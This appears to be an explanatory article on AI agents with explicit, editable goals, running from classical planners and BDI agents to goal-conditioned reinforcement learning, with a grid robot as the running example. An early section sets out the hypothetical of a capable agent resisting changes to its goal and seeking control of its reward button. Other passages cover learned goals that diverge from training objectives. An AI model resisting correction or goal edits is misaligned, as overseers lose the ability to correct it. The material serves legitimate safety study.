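# AI agents with explicit, editable goals: how they are built, whether the goal governs them, and what it costs

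## What an explicit goal is, and the argument for building one in

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and observes the result. A chess engine, a warehouse robot and a language model that operates a web browser are all agents. All three behave as though they had an objective, but agents differ in where the objective is held. Some hold it in a marked location, such as a logical formula, a sentence in a prompt or a module that scores plans, where a person can read it and replace it. In others, the objective, so far as they have one, is spread across the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets in a neural network.

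Storing the goal in a marked location appeals to people who worry about control, because a goal kept there looks easier to inspect and correct than one encoded in the model's weights. Whether it is easier depends on several claims about how agents work. A small example and a few standard terms help distinguish those claims.

### The parts of an agent

In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid seven cells wide and three cells high. Column 4 is a wall with one door in its middle cell, (4,2), which leaves a room of nine cells on each side. The robot starts at (1,1), the bottom left corner of the left room, and its task is to reach (7,3), the top right corner of the right room. It can move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The shortest route takes eight moves.

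The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's cell. The *action* is one of the four moves. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action that marks the result as good or bad; the designer might give 1 for arrival at (7,3) and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, written π(a|s), the probability of action *a* in state *s*. This robot's policy could be a table with nineteen rows, while a robot with a camera would use a neural network. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

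Some agents also look ahead. A *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A *planner* runs many imagined action sequences through the world model and picks the one to which a *cost function* gives the lowest cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Suppose the cost is the number of grid steps from the predicted cell to (7,3), ignoring walls. At (3,3) the cost is four, and the wall is directly in the way. A planner that looks only one move ahead finds that every move leaves the cost at four or raises it to five, so the robot pushes against the wall and stays there.

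A *critic*, or value function, fixes this. It is a learned estimate of the total future cost or reward from a given state. A good critic assigns 6 to (3,3) and 5 to (3,2), the cell beside the door, because those are the actual numbers of moves remaining, so the robot steps down and goes through the door. But these numbers are right for only one goal. If somebody changes the goal in the cost function to (1,3), in the left room, without updating the critic, the robot still heads for the door because the critic also contains information about the old goal.

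### Training objective and runtime objective

People use the word "goal" for both the training objective, which is the quantity that training uses to adjust an agent's weights, and the runtime objective, which is whatever the finished agent pursues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a search through possible policies for one that collects the most expected reward, using feedback from the reward function. Once training stops, an engineer can delete the reward function and the policy will act exactly as before.

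*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, if it optimizes for anything. For example, a designer searched for a bottle cap shape that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap does no searching. A trained network may be like the cap, a set of heuristics that happen to score well, or it may be a "mesa-optimizer", which runs its own search against an objective that training produced.

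The training objective does not determine the objective an agent pursues at runtime. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's training behaviour would have been optimal. Under the simplifying assumption that the agent learns a reward function, it probably learns one from this set, and the reward function the designers wrote is only one member.

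Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and denies that reward is a goal at all. He argues that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. If a person rewards a robot each time it puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens whatever recognises trash and picks it up, and this need not produce a robot that wants reward. Turner reasons from how training works, reports no experiment, and limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model. Even if the argument is only partly right, reading the reward function does not tell anyone what the trained agent pursues.

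One could instead try to read the goal from the weights. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a network of 3.5 million weights. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Using three distances in each maze, they could predict the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings help determine which one is active.

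The researchers examined one layer about halfway through the network. It holds 128 grids of numbers, called channels, and they found by eye that 11 of these track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most probable move at the point where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. They could often send the network to a spot they chose by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers.

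This counts against the view that learned objectives are completely unreadable, but the control was partial. Mini and colleagues scored each edit by the average probability (a geometric mean) of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes the score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network must contain cheese-seeking machinery that they had not found. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to steer to. This was also a favourable case, because the network was small and the researchers knew which object to look for. The other way to change a learned objective is retraining, which brings back the problem of the red door because it again scores only behaviour.

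### The goal slot and its four forms

A *goal slot* is an identified place in an agent's architecture that is meant to hold its runtime objective. Labelling a component as the goal does not show that it governs anything. A reward function used only in training is not a goal slot, because it is no longer present when the agent acts. The idea of a separate place for goals is common enough that *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, puts the specification of goals, constraints and budgets first among an agent's core components, apart from the world model, the planner and the model of value.

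The oldest form of explicit goal is a logical formula. The designer specifies the possible states and what each action does, and the goal is a condition that the final state must satisfy. A search procedure then looks for a sequence of actions that leads to such a state.

In the policy-input form, a trained network receives the goal alongside the state. This is a goal-conditioned policy, written π(a|s,g), and training exposes it to many goals so that one network can serve them all. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the simplest reward for such training: 1 if the state equals the goal, 0 otherwise. It also covers the case where the two come in different forms, say a camera image and a sentence. One network, φ, turns the image into a list of numbers, another, ψ, does the same for the sentence, and the reward measures how nearly the two lists point in the same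 direction:

sim(s,g) = φ(s)ᵀψ(g) / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖ψ(g)‖)

A goal encoded as a list of numbers, like ψ(g), is a *goal vector*. A goal can also be represented much more simply, as an index that picks one of several separate policies. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a short survey, counts such a set of policies and its index as a goal-conditioned policy, and cites work by Kaelbling from 1993 as an example.

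In language models, the goal slot is a piece of text, usually a sentence in the prompt. The same is true of vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction directly to actions. Text is strictly a kind of policy input, but it deserves its own heading for two reasons. A language model learns to interpret the goal mostly from general text, not from training on a fixed set of goals, and the goal arrives through the same channel as everything else in the prompt.

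The last form is a cost module, a separate component that scores the states a world model predicts. In LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a task objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and the agent finds the action sequence that minimizes the objectives. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, another module, called the configurator, sets up the cost for the task at hand, so the cost need not come directly from a person.

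The table below shows what the four slots hold for the robot in two rooms. The edit in the third column sends the robot to (5,1), the bottom-left cell of the right-hand room.

| Form | Slot content for goal (7,3) | Content after the edit | What turns the content into moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | at(robot, 7, 3) | at(robot, 5, 1) | Search through written action rules |
| Policy input | g = (7,3), or a goal vector computed from a picture of that cell | g = (5,1), or a vector from another picture | The trained network π(a\|s,g) |
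| Text | "Go to the top right cell of the other room" | "Go to the bottom left cell of the other room" | A language model or vision-language-action model |
| Cost module | C(s) = steps from s to (7,3) | C(s) = steps from s to (5,1) | Search through a world model's predictions |

Real systems mix these. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI, covers planning modules that turn a perceived state and a goal into actions, including some that combine neural and symbolic methods. A robot might take its goal as a sentence, have a language model translate the sentence into a formula, and pass the formula to a search procedure. It then has two goal slots, and a translation error can make the two goals differ.

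### The argument for a goal slot

LeCun claims that systems of the cost-module kind can be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", though a critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, grants this only if someone first solves a hard problem in one part of the cost. For goal slots in general, the argument needs six premises:

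1. The agent obeys the slot. If someone changes the goal there and keeps all else fixed, what the agent brings about changes in the way the new goal says. This property is *obedience*.
2. People can tell what the slot's content refers to.
3. Nothing else in the system acts as an objective. This property is *exclusivity*.
4. People can change the content without resistance from the agent.
5. Systems of this kind perform well enough for people to use them.
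6. Having the slot makes the system safer.

Evidence for one of these premises is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Showing that a robot goes wherever its instruction sends it, for example, supports obedience but not exclusivity. The premises are also partly dependent on each other. Without obedience, an edit the agent does not resist still changes only a label, and the goal slot cannot be what makes the agent safe, even if the agent happens to be harmless. Most of the other premises can fail individually.

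Obedience can fail even when the slot holds the right goal, people can read it and no other goal competes with it. For example, if the robot's world model wrongly shows a locked door as open, the robot never reaches the other room, whichever of that room's cells is in the slot. Exclusivity can fail in an obedient agent, such as a robot that reaches any cell it is sent to but always goes by way of its charger because training also rewarded a full battery. The maze network is a less clear-cut case, since its learned tendency to go to the corner competed with the goal of reaching the cheese and sometimes overrode it. An agent that picks its policy by index may respond perfectly when the index changes from 3 to 7, but a person without the table of goals won't know what the new index refers to or what the agent will now do.

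An agent may resist having its goal changed even if all of that goes well. In Turner's essay, a capable agent that has learned to put trash away would decline to press its own reward button, because it would foresee that pressing it would change what it later pursues. A footnote credits Quintin Pope with the remark that such an agent would probably want control of the button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. This reasoning doesn't require the goal to be hidden, because a planner that scores every plan by its current goal will also use that goal to score the plan of letting someone replace it. The argument assumes an agent that can model changes to itself, so it doesn't apply to the robot in two rooms, which has no representation of its own goal slot.

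An agent can also fail on performance alone. A classical planner on the grid follows its formula, has no other objective and does not resist edits, but it needs a complete written description of the states and of what each action does, which nobody has for an ordinary kitchen.

The safety premise can fail even when the other five hold, because an agent can faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates two errors that look alike from outside. In one, the cost function leaves out a hazard; in the other, it includes the hazard but the system underestimates the cost. Only the second is a failure to carry out the stated objective. If a vase stands in the doorway and the robot's cost counts only distance to (7,3), the robot knocks the vase over while correctly pursuing the goal in its slot. The error can also lie in what the designer included. Marklund, Infanger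 and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a designer who thinks the door is the hard part might add a bonus for standing near it, and a robot that optimizes the sum of the two terms may score best by never leaving the doorway.

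## Goals as logical formulas: classical planners and belief-desire-intention agents

Of the four kinds of goal slot, the logical formula has the link to behaviour that is easiest to state exactly. For the robot in two rooms, the search needs only a description of the world, a list of actions and the goal, which together fit on a page.

### Facts, actions and a goal

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, at SRI International, developed a planner named STRIPS, and later planners adopted its way of describing problems. A state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds or deletes. Most planners now read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998 for a planning competition.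 A PDDL domain file defines the types of facts and actions, and a separate problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal.

The two-room domain needs only one action:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at robot ?from) (adjacent ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at robot ?to) (not (at robot ?from))))
```

The problem file names each of the nineteen cells by its coordinates, so c73 is (7,3). It contains the initial fact `(at robot c11)` and 52 `adjacent` facts, two for each of the 26 pairs of neighbouring cells. The wall needs no entry because the robot can move only between cells listed as adjacent. The goal is one line, `(:goal (at robot c73))`.

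The simplest planner tries every available move from each state it reaches. In c11, the preconditions hold for two moves, up and right. The planner records the state each move leads to, then repeats this from those states, and reaches c73 after eight rounds. One of the plans it can return is right, right, up, right, right, right, right, up. Larger problems need more efficient search, because each independent fact doubles the number of possible states. Adding ten light switches, for example, would turn the nineteen states into 19,456.

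To redirect the robot, a person changes c73 to c51 and reruns the planner, which now returns a plan of six moves. The planner has no learned critic that could keep steering the robot toward c73.

### What a valid plan guarantees

Let s₀ be the initial set of facts and a₁ to aₙ the actions of a plan. Each action produces a new set:

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ)

Here del(aᵢ) and add(aᵢ) are the facts that aᵢ deletes and adds. The plan is valid if the preconditions of every aᵢ hold in sᵢ₋₁ and the goal formula is true in sₙ. A separate program can check this by computing the sets in order, so nobody has to trust the planner.

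This guarantee applies to the model, and it carries over to the world only if the initial facts are true, each action does exactly what its description lists, and nothing else changes the facts in the meantime. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) gives the standard assumptions of classical planning: the world is static, deterministic, fully observable and discrete.

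Suppose the door is locked but the problem file still lists the doorway as adjacent to (3,2). The eight-move plan is still valid, but the robot gets to (3,2), pushes against the door four times, moves up and finishes at (3,3). It can't detect the failure because, as Aha points out in *Goal Reasoning* (2018), the classical formulation doesn't include monitoring of the plan's execution. Engineers usually add monitoring and replanning to the planner, but the proof of validity doesn't cover these additions.

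The formula is also only a condition on the final state, so every plan that satisfies it is equally valid. If the domain has no fact about the vase in the doorway, breaking the vase cannot make a plan worse. If the domain does have a fact `(intact vase)`, and moving through the doorway deletes it, the designer can add it to the goal. A planner that searches exhaustively will then report that no plan exists, since the grid has only one door. That is better than a broken vase, but the designer had to account for the vase in both the domain and the goal.

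### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Planning from scratch takes time, and the world may change before the planner finishes. One response drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions are partial plans an agent has committed to carrying out. He held that they play their own part in practical reasoning and are not just a combination of beliefs and desires. Computer scientists turned this account into the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of agents.

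In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In a program, all three are usually data structures that a person can print out. An agent of this kind mostly chooses its plans from a *plan library* that programmers wrote in advance. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes how the agent selects a plan that suits its current beliefs and adds it to an intention base, which holds the partly executed plans it has committed to.

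Commitment needs a rule for when to stop. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop its goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three strategies:

- A *blindly committed* agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it.
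- A *single-minded* agent also drops it when it no longer believes it can achieve it.
- An *open-minded* agent also drops it when it no longer has the desire behind it.

The choice affects whether people can edit the agent's goals. If someone deletes the robot's desire to reach (7,3) while the robot is in the doorway, only the open-minded robot stops. The other two keep moving because the intention outlasts the desire, and someone who looked only at the list of desires would not know why.

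AgentSpeak, which Rao introduced in 1996, turned the model into a small programming language. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, use this plan as an example:

`+!l(X,Y) : bc(B) & B > 0.2 ← go(X,Y)`

The part before the colon is the trigger. The exclamation mark denotes a goal and the plus sign its addition, so the plan becomes relevant when the agent acquires the goal of being at location (X,Y). The middle part is a condition on the agent's beliefs, here that the battery charge is above 0.2. The part after the arrow is what the agent does.

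The interpreter picks an event, collects the plans whose trigger matches it, discards those whose condition doesn't follow from the agent's beliefs, and selects one of the rest, which becomes an intention. If a plan contains a further goal, that goal raises a new event, and the interpreter stacks the plan chosen for it on top of the plan that contains the goal.

### Goals that describe a state and goals that start a procedure

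A *declarative* goal describes a state to bring about, while a *procedural* goal is an event that triggers a plan. The formula `(at robot c73)` is declarative. The goal in the AgentSpeak plan works as a procedure call, although it looks declarative. Renaming `l` to `banana` in both the trigger and the event would not change the robot's behavior.

The difference matters when an action fails and the robot doesn't detect it. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on its way to (7,3) and it stops at (7,2), but its motors report that they carried out the command. The plan has run to its end, so the interpreter removes it along with the goal. The robot is in the wrong cell with nothing left to do and no record that it was meant to reach (7,3).

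*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) makes the same point with the example of a cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table where there is food. If someone moves the food while the cat is on its way, the cat completes its plan but finds an empty table. Winikoff and colleagues observe that BDI platforms had adopted procedural goals to avoid lengthy deliberation in fast-changing environments. As a result, an agent could not check whether it had achieved a goal, whether the goal had become impossible, or whether two goals conflicted.

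Their remedy is a construct, written Goal(s, P, f), that separates the success of a goal from the success of a plan. It tells the agent to achieve condition *s* using the set of plans *P*, and to fail if *f* becomes true. The agent runs a plan from *P* and stops as soon as *s* or *f* holds, even in the middle of the plan. If the plan ends and neither holds, the agent tries again. If *s* is "at the food" and *f* is "there is no food", the cat keeps looking after it finds the table empty, and stops early if it comes across food on a shelf.

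Hübner and colleagues get much of this without changing AgentSpeak. They add a test to the end of the plan, `go(X,Y); ?l(X,Y)`, where the question mark checks whether the agent believes it is at (X,Y). If not, the plan fails, and the programmer can supply another plan that tries again. The test checks only the agent's beliefs, so a robot whose faulty sensor wrongly places it at (X,Y) would still pass.

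GOAL is an agent programming language built around declarative goals. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, describes agents that each have a belief base and a goal base, both sets of logical formulas. The goal base cannot contain a formula the agent already believes, so a goal disappears once the agent believes it has achieved it. By default the agent keeps each goal until then, a policy called blind commitment, but a program can override this with the action `drop`, which removes unachieved goals. The action `adopt` adds new ones. Goals may contradict one another because the agent can achieve them at different times, such as being at home and being at the movies.

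Their example is a shopping agent with the goal of having bought two books, one of them Bratman's. It follows four rules. Under one of them, roughly, the agent searches for a book if it believes it is on the shop's main page, doesn't believe the book is in its cart, and has the goal of having bought it. The agent checks its goal base each time it applies a rule, so when someone drops a goal, the rules that depend on it stop applying at once. But an edit can come too late. If both books are in the cart and the user drops the goal of buying one, the agent can still take the action `pay_cart` because of its goal for the other book. That action pays for everything in the cart, and none of the agent's actions takes a book out.

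Editing a goal also has a more limited effect in GOAL than in a classical planner. A planner accepts any formula that its domain can express and searches for a way to make it true. A GOAL agent can adopt the goal of being at home, but it will do nothing about it if none of its rules mentions that goal. Similarly, a goal in AgentSpeak fails if the library has no matching plan. Later designs tried to combine the two approaches. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) brings event goals, declarative goals and goals for which the agent plans ahead into a single language.

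### Agents that change their own goals

In all of these systems, a programmer or user sets the top-level goal. Aha surveys work on *goal reasoning*, in which the agent can replace that goal itself. An unmanned underwater vehicle, for example, may be out of contact with its operators for weeks, and nobody can write down in advance the right goal for every situation it might meet.

Goal-driven autonomy, one design that Aha's group used, has four steps, which the robot at the locked door can illustrate. First, the robot detects a mismatch between its plan, which predicts that it will be in the doorway after the fourth move, and its observation that it is still at (3,2). Second, it generates an explanation, for instance that the door is locked. Third, it formulates a new goal, perhaps to fetch a key. Fourth, it decides which of its pending goals to send to the planner.

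A person can still read the current goal of such an agent, but it may be one that no person set. In the formal model that Aha takes from Michael Cox, a function β(s, g) → g′ takes the current state and goal and returns a possibly different goal. To control the agent, a person has to understand β as well as g, because an operator's edit lasts only until β replaces it. By design, these agents lack the safeguard of blind commitment, under which only achievement or an explicit command removes a goal. Aha thinks that how agents reason about their goals deserves more attention, particularly from AI safety researchers.

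*An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) starts from the premise that an agent in an unpredictable environment must regularly evaluate whether its goals are still the right ones to pursue. The paper includes maintenance goals, which are conditions to keep true, such as having a charged battery.

### Having a language model write the formula

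Few people can write PDDL, so researchers now use language models to translate ordinary requests into it. The model writes the formula and a conventional planner finds the plan, which is different from giving a language-model agent its goal as plain text. Balyo and colleagues at the company Filuta AI tried this for video game testing. Their coworkers wrote 90 goals in plain English, and more than half of these came from people who had never used PDDL. The researchers gave each model the domain file, a list of objects and the request, and told it to say so if the goal could not be expressed.

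Six models from 2025 responded correctly to 92% to 96% of the 90 goals. Half of the goals were impossible to express, and most of the errors were on these. Each model wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 impossible goals, an error rate of 4% to 9%. An earlier prompt that didn't give reasons why a goal might be inexpressible produced many more of these errors. This kind of error matters most for a goal slot, because the planner then pursues a well-formed goal that nobody requested. For example, one of the impossible requests was to eliminate an opponent with a shotgun. A translator could leave out the shotgun and write a formula only for the opponent's elimination, and the planner would accept it.

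The impossible requests also include many things that a formula over final states cannot express. Some have time limits, such as harvesting 10,000 resources within 20 minutes. Others are comparisons, such as checking that a rifleman takes longer than a rocket launcher to destroy a tank. Even a request listed as translatable loses part of its meaning: "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" becomes a goal clause that can state the amount but not the speed.

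Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, in which the model writes the whole problem file, including the initial facts. They measured how often a planner could solve the generated problem and how often it meant the same as a reference problem. The table gives their figures for Planetarium, a benchmark that can test for equivalent meaning, after up to two rounds of repair. The first number in each cell is for a prompt without a worked example and the second for a prompt with one.

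| Model | Planner found a valid plan | Problem had the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% / 83% | 27% / 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% / 100% | 93% / 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

For the small model, a valid plan was poor evidence that the problem was the right one. The newer models nearly closed this gap, although the descriptions in these benchmarks are fairly formal and already close to PDDL. The result is less clear for PDDL 2.1, which adds time and numerical quantities. The pipeline accepted 93% to 100% of the newer models' problems, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. Rosa and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't prove an error, since the same task can have several correct encodings. Some mismatches were real errors, though, such as leaving out the line that tells the planner what to minimize.

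Language models do not yet remove the need for a hand-written domain. Rosa and colleagues supply a correct one in every test, and Balyo and colleagues say that models cannot yet replace experts in writing it. This is tolerable for a video game, because one domain can serve hundreds of tests and the program can read the initial facts directly from the game. In a real kitchen, the program would have to get those facts another way.

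Automating the check on whether the formula matches the request is also hard. Rosa and colleagues used a language model as a critic to compare each problem with its description, and judged 24 cases by hand. The critic's verdict matched theirs in 13. It rejected eight faithful translations, and three of the twelve it accepted were unfaithful.

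## Policies trained to take a goal as input

The planners in the previous section need someone to write down what every action does. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), learns this from experience instead. It is a trained network that chooses an action a given the state s and goal g, and it replaces the planner's search, which anyone could check.

### One value function for many goals

Leslie Kaelbling set out the problem of training one agent for many goals in 1993, in *Learning to Achieve Goals*. A critic for a single goal scores a state, or an action in a state. If the goal can change, the critic needs the goal as a further argument:

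Q(s,a,g) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

This is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts to reach *g*. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The usual reward is sparse, with −1 for each move that doesn't end at the goal and 0 for each move that does. The agent therefore maximizes the total by reaching the goal as soon as possible.

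Suppose the robot is at (3,2), the cell beside the door, and γ = 0.9. For the goal (7,3), moving right has a value of −3.44 and moving left −4.69, so the robot goes through the door. For the goal (1,3), moving right still has a value of −3.44 but moving left has a value of −1.9, so the robot turns back. Unlike the critic in the first example, this one does not become outdated when somebody changes the goal.

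A table of these values needs 1,444 entries even on this small grid (19 cells, four moves, 19 goals), and experience with one goal doesn't improve the entries for neighbouring goals. In 2015 Schaul and colleagues replaced the table with a single network that takes the goal as an input, which they called a universal value function approximator. It can generalize to combinations that were not in its training.

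### Learning from failed attempts

Sparse rewards are easy to write but hard to learn from, because an untrained agent may never reach the goal and so receive only −1. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a string of *n* bits that the agent must turn into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, and an agent that flips bits at random will practically never reach the target.

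Hindsight Experience Replay stores each failed attempt a second time, as if the state it reached had been the goal. Suppose the robot starts at (1,1) with the goal (7,3), moves right, up, right and up, and runs out of time at (3,3). The original rewards are all −1, so they don't favor any of these moves over another. The algorithm copies the four moves, replaces (7,3) with (3,3), and recomputes the rewards. The last column shows the values the critic converges to for the new goal.

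| Move | Reward for goal (7,3) | Reward for goal (3,3) | Q for goal (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) → (2,1) | −1 | −1 | −2.71 |
| (2,1) → (2,2) | −1 | −1 | −1.9 |
| (2,2) → (3,2) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (3,2) → (3,3) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which moves the robot chooses but not where a move takes it. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions a different policy chose. Relabelling also assumes that, for any state, we can name a goal that the state satisfies. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal as a test that a state passes or fails, much like a goal in PDDL, so it may concern only part of the state, such as the position of a box.

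The algorithm can relabel each move with any cell the robot reached later in the same attempt, not only the final one, so these four moves give ten different pairs of move and goal. The first goals are easy. As the robot improves, it reaches more distant cells, which then become goals too.

A standard algorithm solved bit strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Three further tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to push a box, slide a puck, or lift a box to a point in the air. The basic algorithm solved none of these without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. The lifting policy then worked on a physical arm in two of five trials, and in all five after Andrychowicz and colleagues retrained it with noise in its observations.

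They also tried rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target instead. This failed on every task, with or without relabelling. One reason they suggest is that such a reward punishes clumsy early attempts, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. Training on many goals was faster than training on one, even when the researchers cared about only one, so an editable goal can come as a by-product of efficient training.

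### Contrastive critics

Relabelling as described still has to work out rewards and update each value toward another estimate. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turn the problem into classification. One network maps a state and an action to a list of numbers φ(s,a), another maps a goal to ψ(g), and the critic is the inner product of the two:

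f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)ᵀψ(g)

For each state and action in the data, the algorithm samples two states. The first is one the agent visited later in the same trajectory, with sooner states more likely to be chosen. The second is drawn at random from the futures of all the recorded states and actions. Training raises the first state's score and lowers the second's.

A classifier that sees both kinds equally often does best when its score is the logarithm of how much more common *g* is in the first kind than in the second. At the optimum, therefore,

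f*(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g|s,a) is the probability that a future state drawn after action *a* in state *s* is *g*, and p(g) is the probability of drawing *g* regardless of the starting point. If the reward is the probability of reaching *g* on the next step, scaled by 1−γ, then p(g|s,a) equals Q(s,a,g). Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score also has the highest Q.

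Suppose the goal, (7,3), makes up 2% of all future states in the robot's data. It makes up 6% of the states that follow a move right from (3,2) and 1% of those that follow a move up. The scores are log(6/2) = 1.10 for right and log(1/2) = −0.69 for up, so the policy goes right without anyone having to compute a reward.

The critic's Q-values estimate how often the behaviour in the data, a mixture of attempts at many goals, ends up at *g*. A robot trying to reach *g* might get there far more often. An agent that can keep acting addresses this by repeatedly choosing the best-scoring actions, collecting new data and refitting the critic. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure that discards part of the data converges under some assumptions. An agent with a fixed dataset gets only one such round of improvement.

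### Asking for a score

The input can also be a target score instead of a description of a state. Two examples are upside-down reinforcement learning, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2019, and the Decision Transformer, a 2021 design that uses the type of network behind language models. In both, the designer labels each recorded step with the total reward that the episode went on to collect, then trains a network by imitation to predict the action from the state and the label. To use the policy, a person enters a high score, and the network produces the actions that went with high scores in the data.

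If β(a|s) is how often the recorded agent took action *a*, and R is the score, the fitted policy is

π(a|s,R) = β(a|s) p(R|s,a) / p(R|s)

This shows which action usually came before a score of R, which can differ from the action with the best average score. Suppose a trapdoor lies at (1,2), one cell above the robot's start. It drops the robot at (7,2), next to the goal, one time in ten, and into a pit with no exit the other nine times. An episode scores 10 minus the number of moves if the robot reaches the goal at (7,3), and 0 otherwise. Walking through the door takes eight moves and always scores 2. The trapdoor scores 8 when it works, so it averages 0.8.

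In a hundred recordings of each route, about ten episodes scored 8, and all of them used the trapdoor. A policy given a target of 8 therefore steps on the trapdoor every time and averages 0.8. Given a target of 2, the same policy takes the door and gets 2, so the more ambitious target produces a worse result. A critic avoids this problem because it averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes before comparing actions. The problem also disappears where the same action always has the same result, because the agent can then repeat the high scores in the recordings.

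A target score is also a rather narrow goal input. It lets a person ask for more or less of a quantity, but the reward function used to label the data determines what that quantity is. Changing the quantity means relabelling the data and training again.

### Turning a reward function into an input

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, make the reward function itself editable. In this *zero-shot* method, the agent trains without any reward. A person can then supply a reward function and get a policy for it with no further training.

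Training fits two networks, F and B, along with a policy π_z for every vector *z*, so that

F(s,a,z)ᵀB(s′) ≈ M_z(s,a,s′) / ρ(s′)

M_z(s,a,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows π_z. The denominator ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the data. Up to a constant factor, the contrastive critic estimates the same ratio, M_z(s,a,s′)/ρ(s′), but for the mixture of behaviour that produced the data instead of for π_z. In each state, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s,a,z)ᵀz.

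The total future reward for an action is the number of visits to each state times the reward there, so

Q(s,a) = Σ M_z(s,a,s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s,a,z)ᵀ Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

The last sum doesn't involve the action, and it can be computed from sample states and their rewards. Call it

z_r = Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′)

If *z* is set to z_r, π_z chooses the actions with the highest Q-value for the reward *r*, to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

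Suppose the robot's data cover the 19 cells equally and B produces two numbers per cell: (3.8, 1.9) for (7,3), (1.9, −3.8) for (5,1) and (3.8, −1.9) for (6,2). These values are invented, and a real system would use a much longer vector.

| Reward function | z_r |
|---|---|
| 1 at (7,3) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| 1 at (5,1) | (0.1, −0.2) |
| 1 at (7,3) and −0.5 at (6,2) | (0.1, 0.15) |

The formula is linear, so adding the penalty at (6,2) shifts the vector by −0.5 × (3.8, −1.9) / 19, whatever else the reward contains. A person can so edit the reward, where each term has a meaning, and use the formula to update the vector.

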